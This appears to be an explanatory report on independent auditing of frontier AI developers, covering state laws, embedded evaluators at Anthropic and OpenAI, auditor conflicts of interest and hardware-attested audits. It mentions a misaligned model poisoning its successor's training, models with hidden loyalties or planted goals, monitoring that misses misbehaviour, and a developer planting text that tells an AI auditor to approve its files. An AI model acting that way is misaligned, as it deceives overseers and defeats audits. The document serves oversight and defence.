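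New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same revenue threshold as California's law. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Legislators rewrote the act to follow California's law closely, so it should cover modification too.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could be a big improvement, but an auditor who only compares a developer's practice with its framework won't look for hashes or signature checks unless the framework promises them.

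In the EU, the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to provide it. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers they intend to stop. The security measures mainly address unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, but they also protect integrity by guarding against insider sabotage and checking training data for tampering. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

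All of these rules are aimed at catastrophic risks, so they offer little help to an insurer whose provider has quietly switched to a cheaper model.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators should be allowed to work inside developers. It says that testing only the finished model comes too late, because a misaligned model could try to poison its successor while the developer is still using the first model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment, and an outsider can't learn that by questioning a model.

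Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI by giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six evaluators have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

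A developer with the right to redact can still remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

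METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR's account of it. This is better than having to trust Anthropic's, although METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

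OpenAI's evaluators work under tighter limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the November agreements but concludes that they fall short of that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

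The research nonprofit Transluce published its terms in detail. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour:

- They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning.
- They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
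- OpenAI approves the staff in advance. It pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about unreleased models.
- An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is the most serious restriction, since Apollo's argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks arise before release.

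Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to attest. This gives OpenAI some control over the evidence, but a published refusal would at least show readers where to be suspicious.

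Checking the security of the weights doesn't appear to be the main task of any of these teams:

| Team | Main subject | Closest it comes to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, which could include security |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developer | Whether a model interferes with its own or its successor's training |
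| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Whether OpenAI's monitoring misses misbehaviour |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Faults that appear during a training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | None |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring as the overall scope. The assessors would probably not notice if an engineer replaced a weight file after testing ended. However, Apollo, one of the assessors, will have access to training checkpoints and records of changes to training. It could compare the checkpoints' hashes with an independent log with little extra work, if OpenAI kept such a log and agreed to the comparison.

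### Which auditor has the fewest conflicts?

RAND has also studied who could enforce security standards for AI. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven US compliance regimes, including ones for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care, and proposed four approaches. The table adds the main conflict of interest in each:

| Approach | Who would check | Security, as rated by Mitch and colleagues | Main conflict |
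|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | A new federal institute, with inspections and penetration tests | High | The government also buys from developers and regulates them |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | An outside assessor | Medium | The developer would probably pay the assessor |
| Industry certification | An outside auditor and an industry committee | Medium-low | Developers help write their own rules |
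| Self-regulation | The developer | Low | The developer judges itself |

Mitch and colleagues rate the legal approach highest for security, partly because it would apply to every high-risk developer and could require protection against hostile states. It would also be the most expensive for companies. Industry certification costs them less, but a consortium that wants members has a reason to keep standards low. Buyers have already seen commercial certificates that may have meant very little.

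Nonprofits avoid some of these pressures, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

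Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced METR's access. METR can publish without a veto and is willing to disclose redactions, which addresses part of the criticism. The point about revocable authority still stands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

A government agency has authority but may have its own reasons to want a biased model. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a paper from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the executive branch can't be trusted to look for hidden loyalties to itself. The same branch awards contracts, grants export licences for chips and enforces competition law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. A developer could therefore adapt its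 model to an administration's wishes without being asked.

FAI also argues that evaluation is "dual-use" because the access that lets an agency inspect a model could also let it shape the model's behaviour. Security testing has a similar problem, since an agency that found a way to alter a developer's weights might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it.

FAI proposes that Congress give the job of checking developers' security claims to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a new body with similar protection from the president. The evaluator could test the models that government offices use and would report to Congress. FAI wants it to have deep access to the models, because auditors in one experiment found a goal planted in a model only when they had its weights and training data.

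This would remove the conflict that worries FAI most, but Congress isn't neutral either. A majority party could want models to favour its own views, and congressional offices rely on the same commercial products. The president appoints the office's head, although for a 15-year term and with the Senate's consent. The office can criticise a company in a report but can't fine it.

FAI accepts that the executive has good reason to catch models that serve foreign states or their own developers. A sensible division would have security agencies test defences against foreign attackers and a body outside the executive check models for loyalty to officials. Ordinary buyers would still need a private auditor to check which model is answering their requests.

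### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, replace the question of whether an audit of an AI agent is independent with three grades, each from 0 to 3. The grades cover who controls the auditor, how many components an AI auditor shares with the system it audits, and who could have falsified the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

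Transluce would probably get a 2 for control. It is a separate organisation that takes no fee from OpenAI, but it would need enforceable access rights to get a 3. Its evidence gets a 1 because it comes mostly from records that OpenAI could alter, so the audit as a whole gets at most a 1. Recording the evidence in a log with outside witnesses would raise the evidence grade to 2. A 3 would require protected hardware to produce the records, so that OpenAI couldn't falsify them when they are created.

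An AI auditor that shares components with the model it audits can miss the same faults. If the model and its auditor each miss 20% of faults, both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) when their mistakes are unrelated, but 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. Adding more auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. At that correlation, n auditors are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + 0.5(n − 1)) independent ones, so ten are equivalent to about 1.8, and no number is equivalent to more than two.

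Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is illustrative because it depends on values they chose, including a 90% share of common failures between related models.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn that evidence can be genuine but incomplete. In a set of web records they cite, 74 readings stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the tool's limit. A hash of such a reading is correct, but it covers only the beginning of the page. An auditor who hashed a weight file using a tool with such a limit could sign a valid statement about only a small part of the model. They therefore want each record to show whether the reading finished and what it left out.

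### An audit that keeps the model secret

Developers' strongest objection to an outside audit is that it could leak their secrets. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes running the audit inside a trusted execution environment. For secret weights, it would work like this:

1. The developer loads the weights into a protected machine with a suitable GPU.
2. A public audit program, which anyone can inspect, hashes the weights and runs agreed tests on the model.
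3. The chip signs a report containing the hash, the test settings and the results. The weights stay inside.
4. When a provider later runs the model, its server hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in its own attestation.
5. The buyer checks both reports and confirms that the hashes match.

An insurer could then learn that the model answering its requests is the one that got a certain score on a test of resistance to manipulation, which would give some meaning to the hash of a secret model.

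Imamura has only sketched this use. The prototype checked the syntax of a Python script, scanned the script for common security mistakes, and produced a valid signed report on real Intel hardware. It didn't test a language model or match the report to a running server.

A developer could also run many audits and show buyers only the good results. If a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing a randomized test, it has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Imamura advises buyers to specify the audit settings they require. Fixed settings alone wouldn't stop a developer from repeating a randomized test, so buyers should also ask for every run to go into a public log.

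The machine's location also matters because someone with physical access can extract the signing keys of current protected chips using equipment that costs less than $1,000. Imamura therefore wants a neutral company, such as a cloud provider, to host the audit. Neutral hosts may be hard to find for the largest developers, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

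*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts an AI auditor in the protected environment to answer questions that a fixed test can't. The auditor reads private files but can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply reveals at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, too few to extract a 256-bit key. But this limit applies to each session separately, so four sessions could in theory reveal enough. A buyer could use such a system to ask whether a developer's deployment code checks a model's signature before loading it.

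Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers. Each audit of the correct paper took about 20 to 85 minutes. When the questioner received the wrong paper, the system correctly answered that the code didn't match in all 21 cases. It was less reliable on three broader questions, such as whether the code was complete and whether its cryptography was correct. Of the 63 answers to those questions, 18 (29%) changed when the paper did, although the code was the same. Rowstron gives the share as less than 20%, which is true only if the total includes the answers to all five questions.

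Rowstron also emulated the protected hardware feature in the test, because the computer's processor lacked it. The auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini model, so the files were hidden from the questioner but not from Google. A dishonest developer could also plant text in its files that instructs the auditor to approve them. The system would keep a signed record of that text, which might help in court but wouldn't necessarily prevent the false approval.

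In the prototype, the company under audit chooses which outside AI model audits it and supplies the access key. If OpenAI were under audit, it could choose one of its own models. A buyer should insist on a model from a different developer.
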